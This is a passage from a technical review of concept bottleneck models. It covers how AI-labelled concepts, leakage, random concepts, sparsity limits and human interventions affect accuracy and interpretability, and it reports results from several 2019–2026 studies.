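On CelebA, all five models have a task F1 of at least 0.95, but the quality of their concepts differs widely. VLG-CBM predicts gender better than the human-labelled model but has the worst concept AUC, disentanglement and impurity. On CUB, label-free CBM identifies species nearly as well as the human-labelled model, but its concept AUC is 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the human-labelled model.

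The AUC values are doubtful. Debole and colleagues define the score as the area under the ROC curve, averaged over concepts, for which guessing gives 0.5. Most of the AI-labelled models have averages below 0.5, and the researchers don't explain why. An average of 0.17 would mean that concept scores are usually higher when the concept is absent, so reversing them would make them fairly accurate. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing gives the share of images that have the concept, or about 0.12 on Shapes3D. The ranking of the models is still informative, particularly because disentanglement gives a similar one.

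The human-labelled model has the highest LEAK score on CUB, but its concepts aren't necessarily the worst. LEAK counts only cases where predicted concepts identify the species better than the true values do. Very inaccurate concepts seldom do, so a model can score low because its concepts contain too little information. VLG-CBM, for example, scored 0.06 on Shapes3D, where its task predictions were close to random.

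The naive model's LEAK of 0.99 on CelebA probably comes from how its labels were produced. Each question to LLaVA-Phi3 began by stating the image's class, which in this task is the person's gender. LLaVA-Phi3 could therefore use the answer to the task when it judged concepts such as "wearing lipstick". In the DCI analysis, "wearing lipstick" and "goatee" were among the naive model's most entangled concepts.

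On CUB, LaBo was the only model whose backbone had not already been trained on the dataset's species, and Debole and colleagues think this explains its low task score. The AI-labelled models scored below their published results, which came from larger vocabularies: 370 concepts for label-free CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. The researchers suspect that a larger vocabulary passes on more information about the species even when the concepts are meaningless.

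### Why random concepts can work

A small example, not taken from any of these studies, shows how this can happen. Suppose a backbone describes each image with two numbers, a and b, and an accurate classifier uses the score 2a − b. A concept layer inserted between them has two arbitrary units, p = a + b and q = a − 2b, named "red breast" and "striped back". Adding the units gives p + q = 2a − b, which is the original score. A label predictor that gives each unit a weight of 1 will therefore be as accurate as the original classifier, even though neither name describes what its unit measures.

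Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let the backbone produce d numbers, and let each of k concept units be a sum of those numbers with random weights. The best linear label predictor on the random units can approximate any linear classifier on the backbone, with an average squared error of at most:

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

Here w is the list of weights in the classifier being copied, and λ_max is the variance of the backbone's activity in the direction where it varies most. The limit falls steadily as units are added and reaches zero once there are as many units as values in the backbone's activity.

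Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that far fewer units may be enough. If b is always a third of a in the example above, then 2a − b = 5p/4, so p alone is enough. There is evidence that the activity of real networks is similarly constrained and varies in far fewer ways than it has numbers. If so, the number of random units needed depends mainly on how many ways the activity varies and only weakly on d. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this constraint may not hold for every network.

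They tested the idea by giving post-hoc CBMs random concept directions and training only the label predictor. As they added random concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with concepts from Broden, ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge) or GPT-3 were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts. Results were similar on CUB and two other datasets.

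### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Undoing a random mixture usually takes many units at once. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts that the label predictor uses for each class:

NEC = (non-zero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes)

They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, a number of concepts that a person can easily check. To reach it, they start with a sparsity penalty strong enough to remove nearly all the weights, relax it until the NEC is close to 5, and then remove the smallest remaining weights. The table shows task accuracy at this limit:

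| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | not possible | 73.2% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | not possible | 75.8% |

The limit separates random concepts from the others in most rows, but not in the last. With the ResNet-18 backbone, random concepts identified birds much more accurately than label-free CBM and came within seven points of VLG-CBM. This backbone had been trained on CUB, so its activity probably separated the species well enough for a few random sums to distinguish them. An accuracy of 70% at an NEC of 5 would therefore be weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful on this benchmark.

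The limit also makes short explanations more complete. Many explanations show only the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction, even when the model used hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class in models trained on CUB. This changed 49% of label-free CBM's predictions, 81% of LaBo's, and 0.12% of those from VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the limit. Five-concept explanations of the first two models would often have left out concepts that determined the prediction.

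NEC can't detect leakage that enters through the labels. In VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO looks for a concept only in images of classes whose concept lists include it. Suppose only the grosbeak's list contains a certain meaningless phrase, and the detector mistakenly finds it in 30% of grosbeak photographs. Every positive label belongs to a grosbeak, because the detector never looked for the phrase in photographs of other birds. A concept layer trained on these labels learns to recognise grosbeaks, and the label predictor needs only that one concept to identify them.

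*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives examples of this. When the researchers replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM with random text, the model still classified images correctly using one or two concepts. They also built a version that looks for every concept in every image, which removes this source of information about the class. That version requires many more checks, and each photograph in CUB would need several hundred.

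### Random and systematic labelling mistakes

A concept layer can learn accurate concepts from imperfect labels. Suppose an AI model mislabels 25% of photographs for "red breast" at random. The average label for birds with a red breast falls from 1 to 0.75, and the average for other birds rises from 0 to 0.25. With enough photographs, the layer can still learn to distinguish the two groups, because a cut-off of 0.5 separates their averages.

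Systematic mistakes are more harmful. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that reports a boat whenever it sees water. A concept layer trained on its labels will learn to detect water, and more photographs of the same kind won't correct it. For a linear concept layer, they show that training on AI labels gives the same result as training on true labels if, for every number fⱼ(x) in the backbone's output:

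average of (AI label − true label) × fⱼ(x) = 0

The mistakes must be unrelated to anything the backbone represents. Random flips don't meet this condition exactly, because they pull all the scores towards the middle, but they leave most of the yes-or-no answers unchanged.

They tested this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. Each model had to put single objects into one of 36 classes. The researchers measured task accuracy twice, once with a label predictor trained on the model's own concept scores, and once with a predictor that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes:

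| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on images of a different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

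The trained predictor was almost perfect in every case, so its accuracy was no evidence about the quality of the concepts. With the correct rule in place of the trained predictor, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels did barely better than guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time. Its concept accuracy was 85%, but each object lacks most of the listed concepts, so a layer that predicts "absent" too often will still usually be right. The researchers found that Grounding DINO had difficulty detecting the concepts, probably because it was trained on natural photographs and these images were geometric shapes on a white background. Its labels may be much better on ordinary images.

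The third row of the table concerns post-hoc CBMs that learn concepts from a separate dataset. Even correct labels were of limited use when a model learned "striped" from abstract patterns and the task involved striped objects. Developers can check for this problem without concept labels for the task by training a classifier on the backbone's activity to distinguish the concept images from the task images. They then calculate 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. On Elements, this value correlated at over 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy between datasets.

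Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly the mistakes in AI labels correlate with the backbone's activity. This requires true labels, and the resulting ranking of labelling models can be misleading. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so it would rank best, although its concepts were nearly useless with the correct rule.

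### A non-linear concept layer

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the success of random concepts to the design of the concept layer. In label-free CBM, a linear concept layer W_c feeds a linear label predictor W_f, so the model computes W_f W_c f(x), where f(x) is the backbone's output. Because the two weight matrices can be multiplied into a single matrix W, the model is equivalent to one linear classifier, Wf(x), in which the concepts have no separate role.

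To demonstrate the problem, they trained linear CBMs on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One model used words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes", as its concepts, and another used 2,500 random strings, such as "hboxpfschan". Both were more than 85% accurate. Srivastava and colleagues' theorem helps explain this, because the 2,500 strings outnumber the 2,048 values that the ResNet-50 backbone produces. A linear model with far fewer concepts than backbone values is more constrained, so the argument applies less strongly to small vocabularies.

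Tapli and colleagues propose a concept layer with two stages separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the model no longer reduces to a single linear classifier. With this layer, using random strings as concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, to near 60%, while guessing would give 1%. The non-linear layer makes the choice of concepts matter, but meaningless concepts can still carry a great deal of information about the class.

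The change also costs accuracy with sensible concepts. To recover some of it, the researchers use distillation, in which the label predictor learns to imitate the class scores of a second classifier trained directly on the backbone:

| Model on ImageNet100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the backbone, without concepts | 91.3% |
| Linear CBM | 88.0% |
| Linear CBM with distillation | 90.4% |
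| Non-linear CBM | 82.3% |
| Non-linear CBM with distillation | 85.6% |

Distillation trains only the label predictor, so it can't make the concept scores more accurate. It could lead the predictor to use any extra information in those scores. Tapli and colleagues say researchers still need to test distilled models for leakage.

Vision-language models can also be used to judge a vocabulary before training. For each image, the model scores every concept, and the 100 highest scores are converted into shares that add up to 1. The entropy of those shares is low if a few concepts stand out and high if all 100 match the image about equally well, with a maximum of 4.61 (using natural logarithms). With SAIL, a vision-language model from 2025, the average entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for concepts from Roman law.

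The researchers describe the measure as reliable across vision-language models, but their results with CLIP don't support this. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts averaged 4.479 and Roman law averaged 4.480. On CUB, the human-written bird attributes scored 4.46 and Roman law scored 4.42, and this lower score made the legal vocabulary appear more suitable for identifying birds. A low score may be useful evidence with SAIL, but developers can't assume the same of another model.

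### Newer models

Stronger backbones narrow the gap in task accuracy. When Tapli and colleagues combined four backbones with four vision-language models on ImageNet100, accuracy ranged from 85.6% to 96.1%, and the choice of backbone generally made more difference than the choice of vision-language model, which scored the concepts. The best combination came within half a point of a classifier without concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method from October that also needs no human concept labels, matches the accuracy of the network it copies on most of six datasets. On three of the six, it reaches 90% of its full accuracy with 27 or fewer concepts. A model with so few concepts is easier to inspect, but the concepts may still be named incorrectly.

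The labelling models in the experiments above date from 2021 to 2025, so current ones may agree with people more closely. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to produce better labels but to need more computation. More accurate labels would give the concept layer a better target, but a linear label predictor could still use any extra information in the concept layer's scores, as it does in models trained on human labels.

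## What happens when a person corrects the concepts

If a model uses a concept as people do, correcting a mistaken score for that concept should improve the prediction. If the prediction gets worse, either the label predictor was relying on other information in the score or it had learned the wrong rule. This intervention therefore tests how a model uses a concept, which concept accuracy doesn't measure. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a model intervenable if its task predictions improve as people correct more of its concepts.

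Failing this test is more informative than passing it. When a person corrects every concept in a strict bottleneck, the result depends only on the label predictor, not the extractor. The self-driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights would pass, because its rule is right and the person has supplied the right inputs.

### Classifying robots

Skirzyński and colleagues tested interventions on a task in which models sort cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. A program draws each robot from nine body parts, eight of which determine its type through a score:

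- 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- 8 points for pointy feet
- minus 3 points for knees and minus 2 for elbows
- minus 16.5 points for every robot, so that the two types are equally common

The probability that a robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet and knees, and none of the other features, scores 0.5 and has an 89% probability of being a Glorp. Without the knees it would score 3.5 and almost certainly be a Glorp. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the concept extractor detects knees no better than chance.

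The researchers trained models on five sets of concepts:

- **True rule:** seven of the eight body parts in the rule, with correct labels. Elbows are missing.
- **Annotators' list:** the 12 concepts people would probably list after seeing the training robots, with correct labels. This set replaces "pointy feet" with the six specific foot shapes in the training data.
- **CLIP labels:** the same 12 concepts, with labels from CLIP.
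- **Language model's list:** 12 concepts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **CLIP words:** 12 single words ranked by CLIP.

The four designs compared were the ordinary CBM, CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM. Label-free CBM replaced the ordinary CBM for the last three concept sets. CEM and ProbCBM represent each concept as a vector, and ProbCBM also treats the vectors as uncertain. ECBM predicts the type directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, then predicts it from the concepts. For comparison, an ordinary network without concepts was 88% accurate.

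The researchers intervened on a robot only if they estimated at least roughly a 20% chance that a correction would change its predicted type. The table shows accuracy before any correction and after correcting every concept of the selected robots with its true value, averaged over ten runs:

| Concept set | CBM | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% | 86.8% → 90.2% | 87.3% → 91.0% |
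| Annotators' list | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 74.0% → 84.3% |
| CLIP labels | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 82.1% → 73.8% | 83.8% → 72.9% |
| Language model's list | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% | 83.0% → 68.7% | 84.5% → 70.5% |
| CLIP words | 74.2% → 68.4% | 83.8% → 83.7% | 84.9% → 71.2% | 85.4% → 72.7% |

With the true rule's concepts, the ordinary CBM started below the network without concepts and ended four points above it. Most of the gain came from the first correction, which raised accuracy to 91.8%. With CLIP's labels, correcting the concepts reduced label-free CBM's accuracy to little better than guessing.

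The CBM column exaggerates the effect of the labels, because label-free CBM also has a different design from the ordinary CBM. The other columns keep the design the same. On the annotators' list, for example, corrections raised ECBM's accuracy by 10 points when the training labels were correct and lowered it by 11 when the labels came from CLIP. Corrections had almost no effect on CEM when AI supplied the concepts, partly because only about 5% of robots met the threshold for an intervention.

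Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar pattern on real photographs. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. Label-free CBM fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections and recovered to 68.8% after all of them. In a single run on 25 CUB species, the accuracy of the model with human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, while that of label-free CBM fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. Developers might still choose label-free CBM because, without corrections, it was more accurate on CUB than the human-labelled model with every concept corrected.

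### Giving a model its own answers

When supplying a correct answer reduces accuracy, the cause may be the new value itself or the loss of other information in the score it replaced. To separate these explanations, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the interventions on the same robots and concepts but supplied the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. If a model scored "antennae" at 0.7, they set it to "yes". This changes no answers, so a model that used only the answers would make the same predictions as before.

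The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, first with the model's own answers and then with the true values. The changes are larger than in the previous table because this one covers only the robots that received an intervention. Each figure is an average over limits of one correction, three corrections and all corrections.

| Concept set | CBM: own / true | CEM: own / true | ProbCBM: own / true | ECBM: own / true |
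|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.0 / +25.4 | −16.4 / +18.0 | −15.3 / +3.2 | −11.2 / −1.6 |
| Annotators' list | 0.0 / +27.7 | −18.0 / +9.3 | −17.7 / −6.7 | −6.0 / +3.5 |
| CLIP labels | −11.3 / −14.7 | −3.6 / −1.0 | −13.8 / −9.7 | −44.5 / −43.2 |
| Language model's list | −7.8 / −7.8 | −5.1 / −3.7 | −17.1 / −15.3 | −42.3 / −42.9 |
| CLIP words | −5.2 / −5.2 | −5.3 / −4.1 | −17.0 / −15.2 | −40.2 / −41.7 |

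With AI-supplied concepts, replacing the scores with a model's own answers hurt performance about as much as replacing them with the true ones. Most of the loss must therefore have come from the replacement itself rather than the new values. The researchers conclude that these models relied on leakage, which any intervention removes.

The control doesn't show what information was lost, and some of it may have been legitimate. A score of 0.55 indicates uncertainty about a concept, and rounding it to "yes" hides that uncertainty. In label-free CBM, an intervention also moves the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, which may be far from its original value.

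A loss in this control isn't unique to AI-supplied concepts either. CEM lost 16.4 points with its own answers on the true rule's concepts, even though its training labels were correct. But with those labels, it scored 34 points higher with true values than with its own answers, compared with less than 3 points higher under CLIP's labels. The ordinary CBM lost nothing, which suggests that its label predictor already used yes-or-no values.

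Developers need concept labels to compare a model's own answers with the true ones, but not to run the control. They can round any model's scores and measure how much task accuracy the model loses.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

The annotators' list has correct labels and concepts that people would recognise, yet none of the four designs using it beat the ordinary network's 88% accuracy, even after every concept was corrected. The test robots' feet come in ten shapes, but only six of those appear in the training data and the list. For the 40% of robots with an unfamiliar shape, the correct answer to all six foot questions is "no", so the answers can't be used to tell whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the ordinary CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

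The other three designs pass extra information from the image to the label predictor, so they could in principle make up for the missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues investigated why they didn't:

- CEM's vectors contained the missing information. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so the label predictor had no reliable way to learn the difference from its training data.
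- ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". When the extractor can't detect the concept, training makes these two vectors almost identical, so the correction adds little and removes information from the image.
- ECBM was about 8 points more accurate before interventions when the researchers trained it without the concepts. Learning an incomplete list had apparently made its representation of the image less useful.

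ProbCBM's weakness matters more when one class is rare. Under another rule, 87.5% of robots were Glorps, and ProbCBM predicted "Glorp" for every robot. When a person supplied the correct value of one concept per robot, ProbCBM's accuracy stayed at 87.5%, while the ordinary CBM's rose from 83.9% to 95.2%.

### Corrections from people and models that make mistakes

A real user won't always know the right answer. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. They also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to answer from a larger image of the robot. The language model was right about 80% of the time too, but its mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it did no better than chance. Knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting. On average, the ordinary CBM gained 42% as much from the expert's answers as from perfect ones,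 and only 11% as much from the language model's.

Swapping only the answers about knees reversed the result. With one correction per robot and the true rule's concepts, accuracy was 88.6% with the expert and 83.9% with the language model. After the swap, it was 84.0% with the expert and 88.5% with the language model. An average accuracy of 80% is therefore a poor guide to how useful someone's corrections will be.

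More corrections can also lower accuracy if some of them are wrong. The expert raised the CBM's accuracy to 88.6% with one correction per robot but only to 86.0% with all of them, presumably because some wrong answers replaced correct predictions.

The effect of a correction also depends on the weights in the label predictor. Developers sometimes restrict these weights to match expert knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers required the weight on knees to be zero or higher, although the true weight is negative, so it became zero during training. This made the CBM more accurate before interventions, because it no longer used a concept that the extractor couldn't detect. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. Someone who compared the models only before interventions would have chosen the one that benefits less from corrections.

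### Using corrections to save work

In another experiment, models check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts states that one row, column or block contains every digit exactly once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. When a model is unsure, it leaves the board to a person, who can check a few concepts instead of the whole board. Skirzyński and colleagues set each model's cut-off for being unsure so that it would be right about 99% of the boards it decided. They then calculated:

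work saved = (share of boards the model decides) − (average share of concepts a person checks)

The ordinary network decided only 2.6% of boards, while the CBM decided 79.8% without help. Allowing up to three checks per uncertain board slightly raised the work saved by the CBM, to 81.9%. Checking every concept on those boards let it decide 88.5%, but the checks themselves took work, which reduced the work saved to 74.5%. Results varied widely between runs, and the gain from allowing up to three checks was statistically significant only for ProbCBM and ECBM.

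Small mistakes accumulate in this task because one wrong concept can change the answer. Reducing the image resolution lowered concept accuracy from 97.5% to 92.3%, but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. Without checks, the CBM then decided 58.8% of boards.

### The case for keeping some leakage

The robot experiments suggest that leakage makes corrections less useful. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage doesn't have to have this effect, and that removing it entirely would make most concept-based models impractical. Because concept sets are usually incomplete, developers must either accept lower accuracy or let other information through, as Havasi and colleagues did with their side channel.

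He describes leakage as benign when it meets two conditions. Suppose the representation of each concept has a part that an intervention replaces, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part that an intervention leaves alone, Rᵢ. With R for all the residual parts together, the conditions are:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here C is the set of true concept values, Ĉ is the model's representation of them, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency means that the residual parts contain any information about the task that is in the image but not in the true concepts. Localisation means that the part an intervention replaces contains the information that the concept adds about the task. If a bird model has no concept for bill shape, the residual should hold the bill shape, and the replaceable part of "red breast" should hold the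 information about the breast. Correcting "red breast" then leaves the bill information intact.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_task( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

The notation g(x | C := c) means that training computes the representation of image x and then sets every concept to its true value c, so the term is the task loss after a full correction. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this term maximises sufficiency. The term doesn't directly enforce localisation, but he expects localisation to follow because training favours simple solutions, and using the corrected value where it already is should be simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

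Independent training, which uses only true concept values, is the extreme case. The random corrections in CEM's usual training have a similar effect.

He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. Several leaky models initially gained nothing from corrections, including a jointly trained logit CBM, a CEM without random corrections and a hybrid CBM with 500 extra unlabelled units. With L_int, these three improved as he corrected more concepts. Before any correction, the hybrid model identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and its concept scores were about as accurate (an AUC of 0.937 versus 0.939).

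He also compared the label predictors' weights by listing, for each species, the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the hybrid model and the independent CBM had 4.31 of the five in common, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent CBMs trained from different starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts much as the non-leaky one does. However, its 26-point advantage shows that information beyond the true concept values also has a large effect on its predictions. Comparing only the top five units can miss this effect, because five hundred small weights can add up to a large influence.

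The results also depend on what an intervention overwrites. In a hybrid CBM, leaked information in the extra units remains after a correction, but in an ordinary joint CBM the correction erases it. On AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts, L_int made a joint CBM more accurate than an independent CBM before interventions, but the joint CBM's accuracy initially fell as a person corrected its concepts.

### Objections to leaky models

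One objection is that leakage misleads users. Someone who sees scores for "red breast" and "white belly" may believe these determined the species, when much of the evidence came from the 500 unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But even if a strict hard CBM predicts wrongly because it lacks a concept, a user can recompute the prediction from the yes-or-no concept values and the weights. In the hybrid model, the concept values explain only part of the calculation.

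Another objection is that leaked information may be unreliable under distribution shift, when new inputs differ from the training data. Suppose most training photographs of grosbeaks were taken at garden feeders, and the extra units learn to detect feeders. If a new photograph shows a grosbeak in a forest, a user can correct every named concept and the extra units will still count against the right species. In a strict bottleneck, the same corrections would remove the background's influence on the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken interventions under distribution shift, citing a 2025 paper that he co-wrote. He considers such safety concerns legitimate and does not try to refute them, but he regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

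### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int rewards good predictions after a person has corrected every concept, but few users would check all 112 concepts for one bird. Correcting only some concepts can do harm even when correcting all would help. Suppose the car that confuses pedestrians with red lights has a green light when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. The model predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the car stops. If a passenger corrects only the red light, both concepts are marked absent, and the car drives on. Correcting the pedestrian as well would make it stop again.

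Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study this problem. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors, so the paper is partly a refinement of his own proposal. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as the resulting increase in average task loss:

harm(S) = (average loss after correcting S) − (average loss before any correction)

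They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds. Their proof uses a small example, restated here with birds. A model must predict a total that includes 1 point for a red breast and 10 for a black back, and each feature appears independently in half the images. Only the breast has a concept label, and the extractor gets it wrong 1% of the time. An extra unit records whether the back differs from the *predicted* breast value, with 1 for "different" and 0 for "same". The label predictor combines this unit with the predicted breast value to work out whether the back is black.

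Suppose a bird has a red breast but no black back, so the correct total is 1. The extractor misses the red breast, and the extra unit is 0 because both extracted values are "no". The model predicts 0, an error of 1. A user then corrects the breast to "yes". The extra unit still indicates "same", so the label predictor treats the back as black and predicts 11, an error of 10. Over many birds, correcting the breast raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The harm would be greater if a black back were worth more than 10 points.

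The proof doesn't show that such harm is common. In this example, 1% of the totals are wrong both before and after the correction, though the errors are worse after it. Training with L_int would also discourage the arrangement, because recording the back directly would give a lower loss after corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had himself written that benign leakage alone doesn't make a model intervenable, since the outcome also depends on the label predictor. The theorem gives a precise example of that limitation.

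To reduce harm from partial corrections, Verghese and colleagues add another training term:

L_mono = average of max( 0, loss after one more correction − loss before it )

At each training step, the method chooses several random sets of already corrected concepts and one further concept to correct for each set. The penalty applies only if the extra correction raises the loss. It adjusts the label predictor and the extra units but not the concept scores, so training can't reduce the penalty by distorting those scores.

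The first tests of the terms used simulated data with five labelled concepts and covered all 120 orders of correction. Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders were harmful. L_int removed the average harm from correcting all five concepts, but some partial corrections still increased the loss. Adding L_mono reduced the largest harm from a partial correction by up to 99.7%. When the task depended more on unlabelled properties, full corrections did more harm and harmful orders were more common, but the largest harm from a partial correction did not increase.

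The CUB experiment used hybrid CBMs trained on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and tested 512 random orders of correction. Without L_int or L_mono, correcting every concept increased the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it reduced the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful step. Adding L_mono lowered that share to 51.4% and the average of the largest partial harms from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. L_int made the concept scores less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding L_mono reduced it to 0.146.

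The 91.2% figure makes the problem sound worse than it was in this experiment. An order counts as harmful if the average loss rises above its starting value at any point, however slightly. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy with natural logarithms, an increase of 0.0054 means the probability of the right species typically falls by about half a percent of its value. The concepts were also chosen at random, while a real user would probably start with those that looked wrong or important.

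### Interventions on unnamed concepts

A person can change the score of a self-discovered concept but can't correct it, because there is no true value to supply. Changing the score can still show what the concept does. Language model researchers raise or lower the activation of a sparse autoencoder unit and observe the effect on the output, which they call steering. Espinosa Zarlenga compares localisation to a central aim of that research, which is to find units that each respond to a single concept. Steering can show, for example, that a unit makes the model write about birds more often, but not whether the unit should have been active on a particular sentence.

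Interventions during training can also assign meanings to units. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, assigned one of the 22 bird concepts to each of 22 internal units, and trained it with L_int but no concept loss. Corrections then improved its species predictions, and the units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. That is well below the 0.94 of the models trained with a concept loss, but interventions alone did give the units some of their intended meaning. The method still needs concept labels, because L_int uses the true concept values, so the network does not discover the concepts itself.

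If people name a unit after training, they can label some test images and use those labels to correct the unit like any other concept. They first have to decide which scores stand for "yes" and "no", perhaps using percentiles as Koh and colleagues did. If the corrections reduce accuracy, the own-answers control, which uses the model's own rounded answers instead, can help explain why. A similar loss in the control suggests that the label predictor depends on differences in the score that rounding removes. If only the human answers reduce accuracy, the name may not describe what the unit detects.

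Researchers can also run the control before anyone has named the unit, but a good result is not evidence that the unit has a meaning. A hard model always passes, because rounding doesn't change its scores. The arbitrary eight-unit code for 200 bird species would pass too.

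## How much a few concept labels recover

In the staircase-lamp example, the lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Training on the lamp's state alone left 168 perfect solutions, and 160 of them were shortcuts. Suppose someone now labels the top switch in every photograph. The model's first unit then has to report that switch, and only the second unit is free. To get the lamp right, the second unit must distinguish the two positions of the bottom switch. It can do this in two ways when the top switch is down and in two ways when it is up. That makes four extractors, and each works with exactly one label predictor. The last four columns show what the second unit outputs in each solution:

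| Top switch | Bottom switch | Lamp | "Bottom up" | "Bottom down" | "Lamp on" | "Lamp off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | Up | On | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Up | Down | On | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Up | Up | Off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Bottom up" and "bottom down" both have the intended semantics, because swapping yes and no is harmless. The only two shortcuts left are "lamp on" and "lamp off", in which the second unit encodes the task label or its opposite and the label predictor ignores the top switch. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the true position of the bottom switch provides no information about the lamp, but this unit provides one bit. Its concepts-task leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. Corrections can also cause errors. In the "lamp on" solution, if both switches are up and a person sets the second unit to 1 to record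 that the bottom switch is up, the model wrongly predicts that the lamp is on.

Labelling the bottom switch in two photographs would rule out both shortcuts, provided the top switch is up in one and down in the other. If the top switch is down in both, "bottom up" and "lamp on" have the same values, so the labels can't distinguish them. Labels are therefore most useful on inputs where a unit's possible meanings give different values, such as a bird with a red breast but no black back.

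This reasoning assumes that the extractor treats all photographs of the same switch positions alike. But a neural network could fit the two labelled photographs and leave its other outputs unchanged, so only experiments can show how many labels a real model needs.

### Using 100 labelled images

Some autoencoders trained without labels separate the underlying factors well, but researchers need labels to tell which autoencoders do. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested whether 100 or 1,000 labelled images are enough to identify them. They used four datasets with known factors, where 100 images are 0.01% to 0.5% of the dataset.

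One approach uses the labels only to select a model. The researchers trained groups of 36 autoencoders without labels, varying the penalty strength and the random starting point, and scored each model on the labelled images. With only 100 images, both DCI disentanglement and the mutual information gap identified good models. The mutual information gap measures how much more informative about a factor the best unit is than the second best. A third score was less reliable because it requires training a classifier for each unit, which is hard with 100 images when a factor such as the type of car has 183 possible values.

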